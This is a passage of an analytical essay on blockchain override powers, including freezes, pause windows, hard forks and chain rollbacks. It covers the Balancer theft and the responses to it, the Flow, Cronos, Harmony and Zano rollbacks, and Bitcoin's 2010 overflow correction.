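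Binance's lawyers at Gibson Dunn also sent the orders to about 23,500 Bitcoin addresses by attaching notices to tiny payments. Lyon (2026), in *Binance uses crypto dust to freeze $6.5B in stolen bitcoin*, reports that the notices warned of contempt of court but could not freeze the coins. Thompson (2026), in *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement*, explains that this is because nobody can centrally freeze bitcoin. A court can punish whoever holds the keys if it finds them. Until then, its order is effective only against people who run a system with a freeze function.

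These orders mostly preserved freezes that companies had already chosen to make. But Gibson Dunn's "living list" comes closer to what Egorov feared. The firm keeps this list of about 26,000 addresses linked to the theft so that businesses can freeze assets as they move. One litigant's lawyers are thus choosing targets for companies in many countries. The list may be accurate, but a wrongly listed owner might have to persuade each company separately or go to court in Abu Dhabi.

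### Whether declaring the power is enough

Defenders of the council reply that it has deceived nobody. "The Security Council is a feature WE ALL KNOW ABOUT," one user commented under its April report. In the website L2Beat's rating system, a Stage 1 network has a council that can intervene and a Stage 2 network does not. Capozzalo and Russo would let both kinds exist, so that people can knowingly choose between a safety net and strict neutrality. On this view, Arbitrum openly accepts the ongoing drawbacks of having a council so that it can intervene when it needs to. "Decentralization is not a suicide pact," said the investor Haseeb Qureshi, who argued more bluntly for using the council.

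This largely answers the charge of bad faith, and it distinguishes Arbitrum from Ethereum, which contradicted its own advertising in 2016. Arbitrum had published its council's powers, and its token holders elected the members. But Travers Smith doubts that users understood what this meant. Someone who reads that nine people can upgrade a contract may not realize that those nine can send a transaction from any account on the network.

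The defence is weaker on the claim that the power has limits. Nine people must agree, they must justify themselves in public, and voters can replace half the council every six months. These rules govern how the council decides but don't restrict what it can do. Declaring the power honestly also doesn't make it harder for a court to order the council to use it.

A narrower power would help more. If a council could only freeze an account's funds for, say, thirty days, a court could order it to do no more than that. To limit itself this way, Arbitrum's council would have to give up its power to rewrite the core contracts immediately, because it could use that power to restore any others it had given up. It would then also be unable to make quick repairs, such as the one in October 2025 that took about two hours.

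## One flaw, several responses: the Balancer theft of November 2025

One way to limit a power to override is to let it expire. Balancer, an exchange that runs as smart contracts on Ethereum and several other blockchains, built its trading pools so that its team could pause each one only for a fixed period after launch, after which nobody could stop it. On 3 November 2025 attackers used a rounding error to drain Balancer's older pools, along with exchanges on other blockchains that had copied its code. The communities and companies involved had very different powers to intervene, so the theft is close to an experiment in how much those powers help, although the sums and the thieves' speed also varied from place to place.

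### The rounding error

A Balancer pool holds two or more coins that people can trade against. Depositors receive pool tokens, which are shares in whatever the pool holds. The flaw was in Composable Stable Pools, which are meant for coins whose relative price hardly moves, such as ether and wstETH. A wstETH token represents staked ether and was then worth about 1.218 ether. To price a trade, the contract multiplied the amount of wstETH by 1.218 and rounded down to a whole number of units. A unit is a billionth of a billionth of a coin, so the rounding made no difference on an ordinary trade. In a code comment quoted in Rekt's *Balancer*, the developers wrote that the effect was "expected to be minimal".

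The attackers made trades so small that the rounding did matter. Balancer let traders string many swaps into one batch and settle only the net result, so the attackers could take coins out of a pool against pool tokens they had not yet bought. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* traces one such batch:

1. The attacker took out about 4,271 wstETH and 1,977 ether, in exchange for 6,826 pool tokens to be supplied by the end of the batch. This left a ten-millionth of each coin in the pool.
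2. The attacker swapped until only 5 units of wstETH remained, and then asked for 4 of them. These were worth 4.87 units of ether, but the contract rounded that down to 4, about 18% too low.
3. The attacker repeated this cycle 25 times. The errors lowered the contract's measure of the pool's value, and the price of pool tokens fell with it.
4. The attacker bought 6,846 pool tokens for about 11 wstETH and 13 ether, settled the batch and kept the rest.

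Several security firms had examined Balancer's code. Trail of Bits writes in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) that it reported a rounding risk in its 2021 review, when the risk did not look severe. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, say the firm's audits covered versions of the code that predated the flaw.

### How much the attackers took

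On the day of the theft, Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) carried an estimate of $128 million, which many later reports repeated. CertiK's first total was about $130 million, of which Balancer lost $113 million. The rest was stolen from two exchanges that ran copies of Balancer's code, BEX on the Berachain blockchain ($12.4 million) and Beets on Sonic ($3.8 million).

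Balancer's final report gave a total of $121.1 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. Of this, attackers still held $75.4 million, and $45.7 million was "protected or recovered". The second figure includes $19.3 million that the attackers never took, held in pools that Balancer had paused. Without it, the theft comes to about $102 million. Elem and Talmon, citing the same report, put the theft at $94.8 million.

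Attackers therefore took between $95 million and $113 million from Balancer itself and about $16 million from the copies. How much they kept is less certain. CertiK estimates about $96 million after freezes and returns, including money from the copies. The published breakdowns don't explain why this is so much higher than Balancer's figure of $75.4 million.

### Pause windows that had closed

Balancer had released its Composable Stable Pools in several versions, and versions 5 and 6 both contained the flaw. By November 2025, the pause windows of the version 5 pools had expired, but many version 6 pools were still inside theirs.

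According to Rekt, emergency controls run by the monitoring company Hypernative triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert. A minute later, every version 6 pool that Balancer could still pause had stopped trading. Large depositors, including the exchange Crypto.com, then withdrew their money safely. Balancer also shut down the contract that created new pools of this type, but it could not stop the version 5 pools.

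The designers had a good reason for letting the power expire. Anyone who can pause a pool can also trap its users' money, whether by mistake, under pressure or after losing a key to a thief. Users bear that risk for as long as the power exists, whereas the risk of an undiscovered flaw should be greatest when code is new and fall as people use it. A pause power that expires protects users while they presumably need it most, then leaves them with a contract that no insider can interfere with. Elem and Talmon call this aim "eventual immutability".

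The assumption was that any serious flaw would be found before the window closed. Instead, the version 5 pools ran for years with the flaw in place, which showed only that nobody had exploited it yet. Elem and Talmon would therefore let such powers expire when there is evidence of safety, not on a set date.

The contrast between the two versions is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this case, but it is easy to read too much into it, because a pause on the version 5 pools might have come too late for much of the money. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that the attacker needed less than 30 minutes, while Rekt says just over an hour. If the shorter figure is right, a pause 21 minutes after the first alert would have missed most of the main theft. The attacker also moved the money first into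 an account inside Balancer's shared vault and then out of it, and pausing a pool might not have blocked the second step.

A pause would have been more useful against the copycats. BlockSec, a security firm, reports that Balancer's inability to stop the contracts worsened the loss and allowed many copycat attacks. These began within minutes, once anyone could see on the ledger how the first attack worked.

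The paused pools held $19.3 million, but nobody knows how much of it thieves would have taken. The comparison also leaves out what version 5 users gained in earlier years from contracts that no one could freeze. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit, so we can't tell from the theft whether letting the power to pause them expire was a mistake. The theft does show that users of the older pools still faced a risk that the age of the code seemed to have removed.

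Users could still protect themselves by withdrawing their funds. Bankless describes one large holder who had been inactive for three years and withdrew $6.5 million within half an hour of the theft. The theft and withdrawals together reduced deposits in Balancer by 58%, from $443 million to $186 million, AMBCrypto reported two days later. In Balancer's newer version 3, which did not have the flaw, a small committee holds the emergency powers under an explicit mandate.

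### Halting a chain, freezing an account

Once the money had left the pools, any further response had to come from the blockchains it was on or the companies that had issued the stolen tokens. Four of them acted:

| System | Response | Speed | Money affected | Held or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berachain | Halted the whole chain | About two hours | About $12 million | All |
| Sonic | Froze accounts | Within two hours | $3.4–3.8 million | About a fifth |
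| StakeWise | Destroyed and re-issued tokens | Same day | About $28 million | $20.7 million |
| Gnosis Chain | Froze the money, then moved it | Weeks | About $9.4 million | All |

Berachain's validators took the most sweeping of these measures by halting block production, so nobody could make a payment on the chain. The developers then sent them new software that barred the wallet holding the BEX money from paying anyone except the Berachain Foundation. By 4 November the Foundation had recovered $12.8 million (Miller, 2025, *Berachain Foundation Recovers $12.8 Million After Security Exploit*).

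That result is weaker evidence for halting than it looks, because Berachain was lucky in who held the money. CertiK reports that the operator of an automated trading program had intercepted it and promised to give it back. The halt and the blacklist protected against the operator breaking that promise, but they were not tested against a thief trying to escape. The halt also cut off every other user's access to the chain.

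Sonic Labs, the company behind the Sonic chain, used a function called freezeAccount to stop suspect addresses from sending transactions. Elem and Talmon report that 78.5% of the money got away anyway. Many tokens accept a signed permit that lets someone else move the holder's tokens. The thief could sign a permit without sending a transaction, and a second, unfrozen address then submitted it and collected the tokens.

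The thief on Sonic found the flaw in its freeze while the freeze was running. Ethereum's attempted freeze of 2016 also had a flaw, but outsiders found it before the freeze took effect. Sonic had accepted the distrust that comes with a power to freeze accounts, but using that power recovered only about a fifth of a small loss.

### StakeWise uses a power and votes to give it up

StakeWise takes deposits of ether, stakes them to help run Ethereum, and issues a token, osETH, that represents the deposits. It issues a similar token, osGNO, on Gnosis Chain. Both were among the coins stolen from Balancer. As the issuer, StakeWise could act without any validator's help, and DL News' *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds* describes how.

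The token contracts let accounts called controllers create or destroy tokens in anyone's wallet. StakeWise's community of token holders, the StakeWise DAO, owned the contracts and could appoint controllers. Seven people held the keys to the DAO's emergency wallet. They made the DAO a controller, destroyed the tokens in the thief's wallet, created the same number in wallets of their own, and removed the DAO as controller. The total supply did not change, so other holders lost nothing.

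Reports differ on when StakeWise recovered the tokens. AMBCrypto says 90 minutes after the theft began, while DL News says late that night. crypto.news (2025) reports that StakeWise recovered 5,041 of the 6,851 stolen osETH, or 73.5%, and that the thief had already converted the rest, worth about $7 million, into ether. Including the osGNO, the recovery came to about $20.7 million, the largest from any response to the theft.

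StakeWise then proposed to make a repeat impossible. It told DL News that this was the first time it had used the emergency powers and that it "would be right to also make it the last". *SWIP-37*, its proposal to token holders, argued more from security than from principle. The few people who could destroy and re-create anyone's tokens were an obvious target for hackers and for anyone who might trick them into using that power. StakeWise wanted to keep the emergency wallet, but only to block malicious transactions, not to start transactions.

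The vote ran from 5 to 12 December and every vote cast was in favour, according to DefiLlama. The proposal called for the DAO to permanently give up ownership of the osETH contract. This is the kind of commitment Schelling described, and it is stronger than a pledge of good behaviour because a later majority could not take ownership back. But StakeWise would be unable to appoint new controllers, which limits how far it can develop the token, and the victims of any future theft would get no rescue.

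The proposal also made an exception for osGNO, the smaller token. StakeWise suggested keeping ownership of it until a planned product on Gnosis Chain, which needed its own controller, had launched. The power over osGNO therefore remained for convenience, despite the argument against it. Powers to override probably survive more often because they are convenient than because anyone is determined to keep them.

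DL News observed that the rescue had exposed how centralized StakeWise was. Users could have learned this earlier by reading the contracts, but DL News calls the route a loophole, which suggests that few people had thought of it as a way to seize tokens. StakeWise presumably lost little trust over this power while hardly anyone noticed it. After the rescue the power was widely known, and keeping it put more trust at risk.

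### Gnosis Chain's two forks

About $9.4 million of the stolen Balancer money was on Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain closely modelled on Ethereum. To keep it from leaving, a board that governs the chain's bridges first halted withdrawals of the main tokens, which also trapped honest users' coins. Validators then adopted a soft fork to block transactions from the attacker's address. As HODL FM points out, this locked the money away from its owners as well as from the thief.

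On 12 December Philippe Schommers, head of infrastructure at the company that built the chain, asked validators to install a hard fork that would move the money to a recovery wallet controlled by GnosisDAO, the chain's community of token holders. The fork took effect on 22 December, 49 days after the theft, compared with 33 days for Ethereum's in 2016. The Gnosis validators could take as long as they liked because they had created their own delay with the soft fork, whereas Ethereum's developers had relied on one that happened to exist in The DAO's code.

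The work still had a downside for people who had nothing to do with Balancer. DL News' *Gnosis Chain forks to recover $9m lost in Balancer hack* reports that the work delayed an upgrade meant to keep Gnosis Chain compatible with Ethereum.

Schommers told *The Defiant*, a news site, that the fork did not alter the chain's history and so left its "fundamental immutability" intact. The first part is correct, since the record of the theft stayed in the ledger, as it did on Ethereum in 2016. But opponents had understood immutability to mean that coins move only when their holder signs, and these coins moved without a signature.

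### Who agreed to the fork

Coinspeaker's *Gnosis Chain Warns of Validator Penalty Post Balancer Hack Recovery Hard Fork* (2025) calls the fork "governance-approved". That needs some qualification, because GnosisDAO does not directly control the blockchain, according to Gnosis' own documentation. The fork depended on the consent of validators, who gave it by installing the software, and a majority had done so before the deadline.

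Validators who refused to upgrade stood to lose money. Gnosis Chain, like Ethereum today, requires validators to lock up coins as a deposit. If they stop taking part, it withholds rewards or deducts from their deposits. A validator running the old software would reject the new chain's blocks and appear inactive on that chain. Schommers warned in his post, quoted in The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability*, that such validators "will get penalized". The day after the fork, Gnosis repeated the warning to those who had not upgraded. Coinspeaker says the penalties could range from missed rewards to the loss of part of the deposit in extreme cases.

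These penalties were designed to keep validators online, not to punish dissent, but they make the majority's upgrade weaker evidence of approval. Ethereum's miners in 2016 also had reason to follow a fork they disliked if they expected others to follow it, but they had no deposit to lose. Dissenters on Gnosis Chain would also have found it harder to set up a rival chain, because a bridge can honour its tokens on only one version.

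### "Do we hard fork for every hack?"

Lefteris Karapetsas, a supporter of the fork, had been through the argument before, as a Slock.it developer at the time of the DAO theft. He wrote on the Gnosis forum that "choosing not to act is not neutrality". He thought the two forks showed a community taking responsibility for its users.

Most of the forum objections quoted in news reports were about consistency, and few defended the thief's right to the money. One writer complained of "unequal treatment", since victims of earlier thefts on the chain had received no such help. A user called MichaelRealT wanted the community to define a process before the fork that would apply to all similar cases, not just those that benefited a particular party. TheVoidFreak asked what would stop the community from overwriting balances more often in future.

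The analyst Ignas, a co-founder of the studio Pink Brains, asked, "Do we hard fork for every hack?" in a post that Coinspeaker quotes. If the community would act only when a theft exceeded 5% of the money deposited on the chain, why not 3%? DL News put deposits at about $138 million, which would make the Balancer theft nearly 7% of the total, above either threshold. Any threshold would still leave the victims of smaller thefts without help, even though their individual losses could be just as large.

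Ignas also worried that developers would take less care if they expected the chain to rescue them. Balancer had little reason to expect a rescue, since its heaviest losses were on Ethereum, which did not intervene. The danger is greater when an application runs only on Gnosis Chain and its failure would hurt a large share of the chain's users.

He thought the argument over the hard fork came too late in any case, because the soft fork had already ended the chain's neutrality. His argument is strong, because by December the validators, like Sui's in May, could only return the money or leave it locked. A community that wants a real debate about its principles would have to hold it before any theft happens, since there is no time for one between a theft and the freeze.

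### Criteria for the next time

Several people on both sides therefore asked for rules to be set in advance. Luca Winter, whose company Serenita runs Gnosis validators, said he would have preferred not to face the decision and offered to help write ground rules. Sebastian Bürgel, Gnosis' vice president of technology, promised to start drafting a framework in late January 2026 and to submit it to GnosisDAO "if appropriate".

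At a public question session on 7 January, the Gnosis co-founder Friederike Ernst listed factors that the core team might consider before intervening, which Elem and Talmon record:

- the type of exploit and whether it was new
- the type of application it hit
- what the application had claimed about its security
- whether auditors had reviewed the code
- what share of the money on the chain was affected

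These are sensible questions, but they don't determine the decision. The Balancer theft used a new kind of exploit against an application that had been audited several times. Someone could take the audits as proof that the developers had been careful and deserved help, or argue that the audits had lulled users into trusting code that nobody could pause. Elem and Talmon consider audits only a weak guide to risk, partly because auditors look mainly for known kinds of flaws.

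Elem submitted a stricter version to the forum, with a published threshold for each factor and a weighted score to combine them, all fixed before the next incident. In his post *Legitimate Overrides*, he described ranking possible interventions by how precisely they hit their target. He left open how to make new rules apply only to later cases, so that they don't reopen past decisions.

Published thresholds would answer much of the complaint about unequal treatment, because a victim could check the score and the community would have to explain any departure from it. They would also come closer to Buterin's standard of credible neutrality than a decision made after everyone knows who will benefit. But someone has to assign the scores, and whether an exploit is "new" or a developer "careful" is a matter of opinion. Ernst's wording left that judgement to the core team and allowed it not to intervene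 even when a case met every criterion.

Schommers had said that validators should eventually lose the power to censor transactions, and that Gnosis would work towards "a future where no one has that power at all". He gave no date, so the company behind Gnosis Chain was asking people to trust that it would later give up a power it had just found useful. StakeWise, by contrast, had held a vote on giving up its own power within six weeks of the theft.

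The bridge board, whose power is separate from the validators', soon had to use that power again. On 1 June 2026 an attacker drained dozens of accounts at Gnosis Pay, a payment service on the chain. The board's log, kept by Gnosis Chain, shows that the board again stopped the main tokens from leaving the chain and lifted the restriction on 3 June. That freeze delayed people for two days at most and took nobody's coins, so it needed far less justification than the fork.

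## Rewinding a whole chain: Flow, Cronos, Harmony and Zano

Gnosis Chain's fork took coins from one thief without affecting anyone else's payments, but a rollback cancels honest payments along with the theft. Ethereum's developers ruled one out in 2016, and the idea found little support after the Bybit theft. But between December 2025 and September 2026, four smaller blockchains planned a rollback or carried one out. Cronos did so to undo a theft, while Flow, Harmony and Zano were dealing with coins that should never have existed.

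### Holding the same coins twice

If a rollback cancels a payment between two people on the same blockchain, they can often fix the problem themselves, because the buyer gets the money back and can pay again. Transfers between blockchains are harder to repair, because the rollback reverses only one of the two ledgers.

Suppose a bridge keeps a reserve of 1,000 coins on each of two blockchains, A and B. Ana pays 100 coins into the reserve on A, and the bridge pays her 100 from its reserve on B. An hour later, A's validators rewind their chain to a point before her transfer.

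| | Before the transfer | After the transfer | After A rewinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's coins on A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ana's coins on B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bridge's reserve on A | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Bridge's reserve on B | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Ana now has 200 coins and the bridge has lost 100. She may have done nothing wrong, and the bridge's operators can only ask for the money back or sue her.

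Ben, who moved 100 coins from B to A in the same hour, has the opposite problem. The rewind deletes the coins he received on A, but the bridge still has the coins he paid in on B. Let O be the total moved out of A after the chosen point and I the total moved in. The bridge loses O if it refunds people like Ben, but only O − I if it keeps their money. Operators who can't afford the full loss will therefore be tempted to pass part of it on to Ben.

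Exchanges face the same difficulty, because they record customers' balances in databases that a rewind doesn't touch. A customer who deposited coins and sold them for dollars keeps the dollars and also gets the coins back.

This also makes it risky to give users notice. If a blockchain announces a rollback while its bridges are still open, anyone can double their money by moving it out before the rollback. The safe order is to stop transfers off the chain first and discuss the rollback afterwards, so users learn that their recent payments are in doubt only when they can do little about it.

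### Flow drops its rollback

Flow is a blockchain for consumer applications such as digital collectibles. Its software is supposed to move tokens but never copy them. On the night of 26 December 2025, Pacific time, an attacker got round that restriction by disguising tokens as ordinary data. Flow (2026) reports that the attacker took small amounts of 13 tokens and doubled them 42 times, which turned 0.02 FLOW, the network's own token, into about 88 billion.

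The first warning sign, at 1:30 a.m., looked much like a large holder selling. The usual check on the total supply did not trigger because the attacker had copied tokens without using the function that creates them. Validators halted the network at 5:23 a.m., almost six hours after the attack began. By then the attacker had sent more than a billion counterfeit FLOW to exchanges and moved about $3.9 million of real assets to other blockchains.

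Flow first planned to restore the network to a checkpoint from before the attack, which would have erased about six hours of everyone's transactions. Some partners learned of the plan too late to prepare. Abrams pointed out in *Flow’s controversial planned rollback to undo $3.9 million exploit ‘blindsided’ some partners* that the plan would not affect the hacker, who had already left with the money.

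The leading objector was Alex Smirnov, the founder of deBridge, one of Flow's main bridges. In a report republished by the exchange MEXC, he called the decision rushed and said it would probably do far more financial damage than the attack, hurting "bridges, custodians, users, and counterparties who acted honestly". He asked how Flow would deal with people in Ana's position, whose balances would double. Live Bitcoin News reported his warning that people in Ben's position might never recover their deposits. Smirnov urged validators to stop processing transactions on a rewound chain until Flow had a plan to compensate users.

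Smirnov had an interest in the outcome, since bridges bear the loss when balances double, and the attacker had used deBridge to turn 16.1 million counterfeit FLOW into about 493 ether. But Smirnov's objection was right, because a rollback would have recovered none of the $3.9 million and would have created new losses for people who had nothing to do with the attack.

Flow gave up the plan within two days. After consulting exchanges and bridge operators, it chose an "Isolated Recovery Plan", which kept every legitimate transaction. Validators approved software that blocked 1,060 addresses from sending anything. They then gave the Community Governance Council temporary power to remove counterfeit tokens from those accounts and destroy them. Ordinary transactions resumed on 29 December, but Flow's second programming environment, which runs Ethereum-style contracts, stayed read-only until 2 January.

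The narrower remedy also hurt innocent people by restricting their accounts. Investigators had started with a list of about 1,500 addresses, and most of the 1,060 they kept on it belonged to people who had merely traded in pools that contained counterfeit tokens. Flow lifted many of the restrictions within a day, after checking that the accounts were clean. It also blocked deposit addresses at exchanges that had received counterfeit FLOW and said they would stay blocked until the exchanges returned the tokens. Flow promised to compensate trading pools that the attacker had emptied of real assets, using money recovered from the attacker and money from its foundation's treasury.

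On 30 January Flow (2026) announced that the council had destroyed 87.4 billion counterfeit FLOW. That was more than 99% of what the attacker had made, but it left more than half a billion that nobody had seized. A rollback would have erased those from the ledger too, but the exchanges would still have owed coins to any customers who had bought them.

Flow also promised to distinguish clearly between proposals and final decisions in future, and in doing so came close to admitting that its partners had good reason to be confused.

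### Cronos discards two hours

Cronos, a blockchain launched by the exchange Crypto.com, went through with its rollback. On 30 August 2026 an attacker robbed Tectonic, the chain's largest lending market, which lends coins to anyone who deposits enough collateral. The attacker deposited $5 million and used borrowed money to buy TONIC, Tectonic's own thinly traded token. TONIC's price rose almost 300-fold, according to *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026), an analysis by the blockchain data company Bitquery. Tectonic's software valued the attacker's tokens at the new price, so the attacker could borrow everything in its nine markets against them.

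Published figures for the theft range from $74 million to $120 million, mostly because they count different things:

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $74–75 million | Early estimates, which roughly match the dollar stablecoins sent to one wallet |
| $120.4 million | Everything taken from Tectonic |
| About $111.2 million | The part still on Cronos at the halt, which the rollback reversed |
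| $9.19 million | The part that left before the halt, by Cronos's count |
| $8.3 million | What the attacker's four Ethereum wallets held the next day, by Bitquery's count |

The security company PeckShield gave the $74 million estimate on the day, according to Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Researchers Share Insights*. Bitquery found that most early counts had missed another $44.7 million, which went to a contract the attacker had set up twelve days earlier. The last two figures probably differ because Cronos counted what left the chain, while Bitquery counted what the attacker had after converting it to ether.

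Cronos's team noticed the attack after about 36 minutes, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026). Validators stopped the chain 103 minutes after the attacker emptied Tectonic and 83 seconds after the last batch of stolen money crossed the bridge. By 3 September the attacker had put nearly all of the ether into Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's coins to hide where they came from.

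The validators then restored the chain to the last block before the attack, discarding 10,961 blocks covering 1 hour and 54 minutes. Web3 Is Going Great's *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* says that agreement was easy because Cronos has relatively few validators and Crypto.com controls many of them. It also says the chain was down for almost 24 hours, but Cronos Network (2026) announced that blocks had resumed at 23:49 UTC, about nine hours after the halt. The announcement described the restoration as already done, so users had much less chance to object than Flow's partners, who heard about a rollback while Flow could still cancel it.

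Other companies needed longer to recover. Pingoru's *Cronos Mainnet outage* (2026), a copy of a status log from the stablecoin issuer Circle, shows that customers could not redeem Circle's dollar tokens on Cronos until 2 September, two days after the chain restarted. A week after the theft, Cronos was still working with exchanges and bridges to make their records match the ledger.

Cronos called this "a hard decision" and said that restarting without restoring the old state would have left the money in the attacker's control. But by Bitquery's count, three wallets held about 99% of the stolen money still on Cronos. The validators could instead have frozen those wallets and moved the money back to Tectonic, much as Sui's validators had done for Cetus.

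But a targeted fix would have been messier than on Sui. The attacker had put about $60 million into a trading pool and sold other stolen coins to strangers. In 17 minutes, 236 addresses traded $5.1 million in one TONIC pool while the price was far off. Somebody would have had to decide which of them should keep their gains. Rewinding the chain avoided those judgements by cancelling every trade, including those of people with no connection to Tectonic.

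The rewind also returned the attacker's $5 million to their wallet on Cronos, because that money had arrived the day before the attack. The stolen ether stayed on Ethereum. A targeted fix could have taken the $5 million to cover more than half of what was missing.

Tectonic's depositors lost nothing, since their pools held the same amounts as before the attack. The missing $9.19 million must therefore be someone else's loss, presumably that of the bridges that paid the attacker on Ethereum and then lost the matching coins on Cronos. The Block noted that Cronos did not say in its report what would happen about this loss. The rollback protected customers of a lending market that had relied on an easily manipulated price, and it may have passed the remaining loss to companies that had processed transfers correctly.

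### Harmony's week of uncertainty

Harmony split its network into parallel chains called shards. To move coins from one shard to another, a user showed the second shard a receipt proving that the coins had left the first, and the second shard marked the receipt as used. Verichains, a security firm, found that the software looked up used receipts by two labels that were not protected by a signature. Changing a label made an old receipt look new, so an attacker could present it again and receive coins that had not left any other shard. An upgrade in July had been meant to prevent this, but it did not apply to earlier receipts.

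The attacker used the flaw late on 11 August 2026 to forge 3.01 trillion ONE, Harmony's currency, about 200 times the legitimate supply. The attacker then moved almost 2.4 trillion of them in under two minutes. Harmony confirmed the attack at 4:26 a.m. UTC on 12 August and said it was considering a rollback. It released a fix about two hours later and then paused its bridge, which limited people's chances to double coins on purpose.

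The chain kept running after the repair while Harmony studied its options, so legitimate transactions kept accumulating. On 17 August, Harmony announced that validators would return both active shards to their state just before the forgery. The Block's *Harmony plans pre-attack rollback after exploiter forged 3 trillion ONE tokens* (2026) reports that Harmony had considered destroying the forged coins, blacklisting wallets and moving everyone to a new token. Harmony had traced nearly all the forged coins, but many had passed through trading pools and bridges, where destroying them would have hurt other people. On Flow, by contrast, almost 99% of the counterfeit FLOW had never left the attacker's accounts.

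Validators carried out the plan. Verichains dates the rollback to 17–18 August, and *Harmony shuts down over AI fears* (Harrison, 2026) confirms that it happened. Users had known for more than five days that their transactions might be reversed, but the rollback came at most a day after the final decision.

The rollback discarded 109,126 ordinary transactions and 315 staking transactions. Harmony played down the harm by pointing out that 96% of them were automated, including 99,863 by trading bots (Castro, 2026, *Harmony Proposes Rollback To Resolve Hack That Forged Trillions of Tokens*). But people presumably made the other 4,000 or more themselves, and the bots were also trading with people's money.

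Harmony called the rollback the "fairest and most secure" option because it "applies one rule to everyone", but its effects depended on where people had traded. Someone who sold ONE for dollars on a conventional exchange that week kept the dollars, because a rollback cannot reverse trades in an exchange's own records. But anyone who bought ONE cheaply on Harmony itself lost the purchase. Verichains found no verified figure for losses, and exchanges never disclosed how many forged coins they had frozen, so it is impossible to tell how much they or their customers lost.

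On 6 September Harmony announced that it would close the restored chain, saying the threat from "state actors and AI agents" was too great. It planned to move its token to Ethereum but could not move tokens held in smart contracts, and it gave their owners three days to withdraw them. That deadline may have hurt some users more than the rollback did.

### Why forged money is easier to cancel

Reversing a theft takes coins from their current holders and gives them to particular victims. Forgery harms everyone who holds the currency, because the new coins dilute their share. If Harmony's forged coins had stayed in circulation, each holder's share would have fallen to about half a percent of what it had been. Cancelling them restored everyone's share, so nobody could ask why these victims were rescued and not others. That question was never fully answered for the Ethereum and Gnosis Chain forks,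 and it applies to Cronos too.

Cancelling forged coins is also easier to reconcile with a promise not to interfere. The DAO and Tectonic paid out as programmed, and the blockchains underneath worked correctly. On Flow and Harmony, the blockchain's own software broke a rule that every user understood: moving a coin does not create another one. Yago drew much the same distinction in 2016 when he argued against the DAO fork.

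The law treats physical money in a similar way. In England and the United States, a shopkeeper who honestly accepts a stolen banknote can usually keep it, but one who accepts a counterfeit has a worthless piece of paper. People would stop trusting cash if any note might turn out to belong to someone else, or if counterfeits were as good as real notes.

Leaving forged coins alone could also give the forger control of the ledger on blockchains like Harmony, which weight validators' votes by stake, as Sui does. Someone with 200 times the legitimate supply might pledge enough of it to outvote everyone else.

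These arguments support cancelling forged coins, but they justify a rollback only if no narrower method will work. They also weaken once the forger starts spending the coins. On Flow, the attacker swapped 36.6 million counterfeit FLOW in a trading pool called KittyPunch for about 160 ether and $1.8 million in stablecoins. This was a theft from the people who had deposited those assets. Someone who sold real goods for forged coins also loses the price of the goods when validators cancel the coins.

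The hardest case for the argument is Zano, a privacy-focused blockchain that discarded about a month of history in September 2026 after unauthorized coins had entered circulation. Zano hides the amounts that people send, so outsiders can't trace forged coins between wallets as Flow's investigators did, and it may not have been possible to destroy only the forged coins. But in a month people can earn and spend a salary, and coins can pass between many honest users. People who had accepted genuine coins as payment during that month lost them, as did people who had accepted forged ones.

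## Bitcoin: the 2010 correction and the choice over coins with exposed keys

Bitcoin also once cancelled forged coins. On 15 August 2010, when the network was nineteen months old, somebody made a transaction that created about 184 billion bitcoins, roughly 8,800 times the intended maximum supply. New software erased them within a day.

Bitcoin's software stored totals in a format with a maximum of about 92.2 billion coins, and a larger total wrapped round to a negative number. The forger made two payments, each just under the limit. Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* (2010) explains that the software checked that neither payment was negative but did not check whether their sum overflowed. The software counted the sum as about minus 0.01 bitcoin, which was less than the 0.5 the forger had put in, so the miner collected the difference of 0.51 as a fee.

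The developer Jeff Garzik posted about the strange block an hour after it appeared. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, warned users not to trust any later transaction, according to Bitcoin Institute's *Bitcoin v0.3.10* (2010). Learn Bitcoin puts Nakamoto's draft fix at 20:59 UTC, less than three hours after Garzik's post, and the finished code at 21:35. The new rule rejected sums that overflowed and any transaction paying out more than 21 million bitcoins, according to a note on *Bitcoin Block 74,638*.

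The correction was a soft fork, and miners who installed it started again from the last good block. Bitcoin's software follows the valid chain with the most computing work behind it, so once the new branch overtook the old one, even machines running the old software switched to it. That took about fifteen hours according to Learn Bitcoin and just under nineteen according to Bitcoin Institute.

The 2010 correction also, in effect, rolled back most of a day's blocks, but the consequences were mild. Miners could include honest payments from the discarded blocks in the new branch because their signatures were still valid. The main losers were miners who had earned rewards on the old branch.

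### Why hardly anyone objected

The correction took away nothing that anyone had acquired honestly. Learn Bitcoin argues that letting the coins stand would have ended Bitcoin, because the cap of 21 million is the only reason to hold any bitcoin. That is an exaggeration, but every holder relied on the promise of a cap, and in this case only an override could keep that promise.

The 2010 correction was also easy to carry out because nearly everyone ran the same program and trusted its inventor, and few businesses kept records that a rollback could contradict. These conditions did not last. Nakamoto left the project in 2011, and Bitcoin grew into an asset worth about $1 trillion. Roberts (2026), in *Bitcoin faces its biggest crisis yet*, counts only a handful of significant updates over the years, each made after months or years of infighting. Bitcoin's users came to accept repairs to broken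 software but not the reversal of transactions that followed the rules.

That distinction may not settle the next case. If somebody learns to forge the signatures that authorize payments, Bitcoin's software will still work as designed and every theft will follow its rules, but only because the mathematics it relies on has failed.

### Coins whose keys anyone can see

A bitcoin's owner can instantly calculate a public key from the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check a signature made with the private one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to calculate the private key from the public key. The security of Bitcoin's two signature schemes, ECDSA and Schnorr, depends on this elliptic-curve calculation being hard to reverse. A large enough quantum computer or a good enough mathematical discovery could make reversing it practical.

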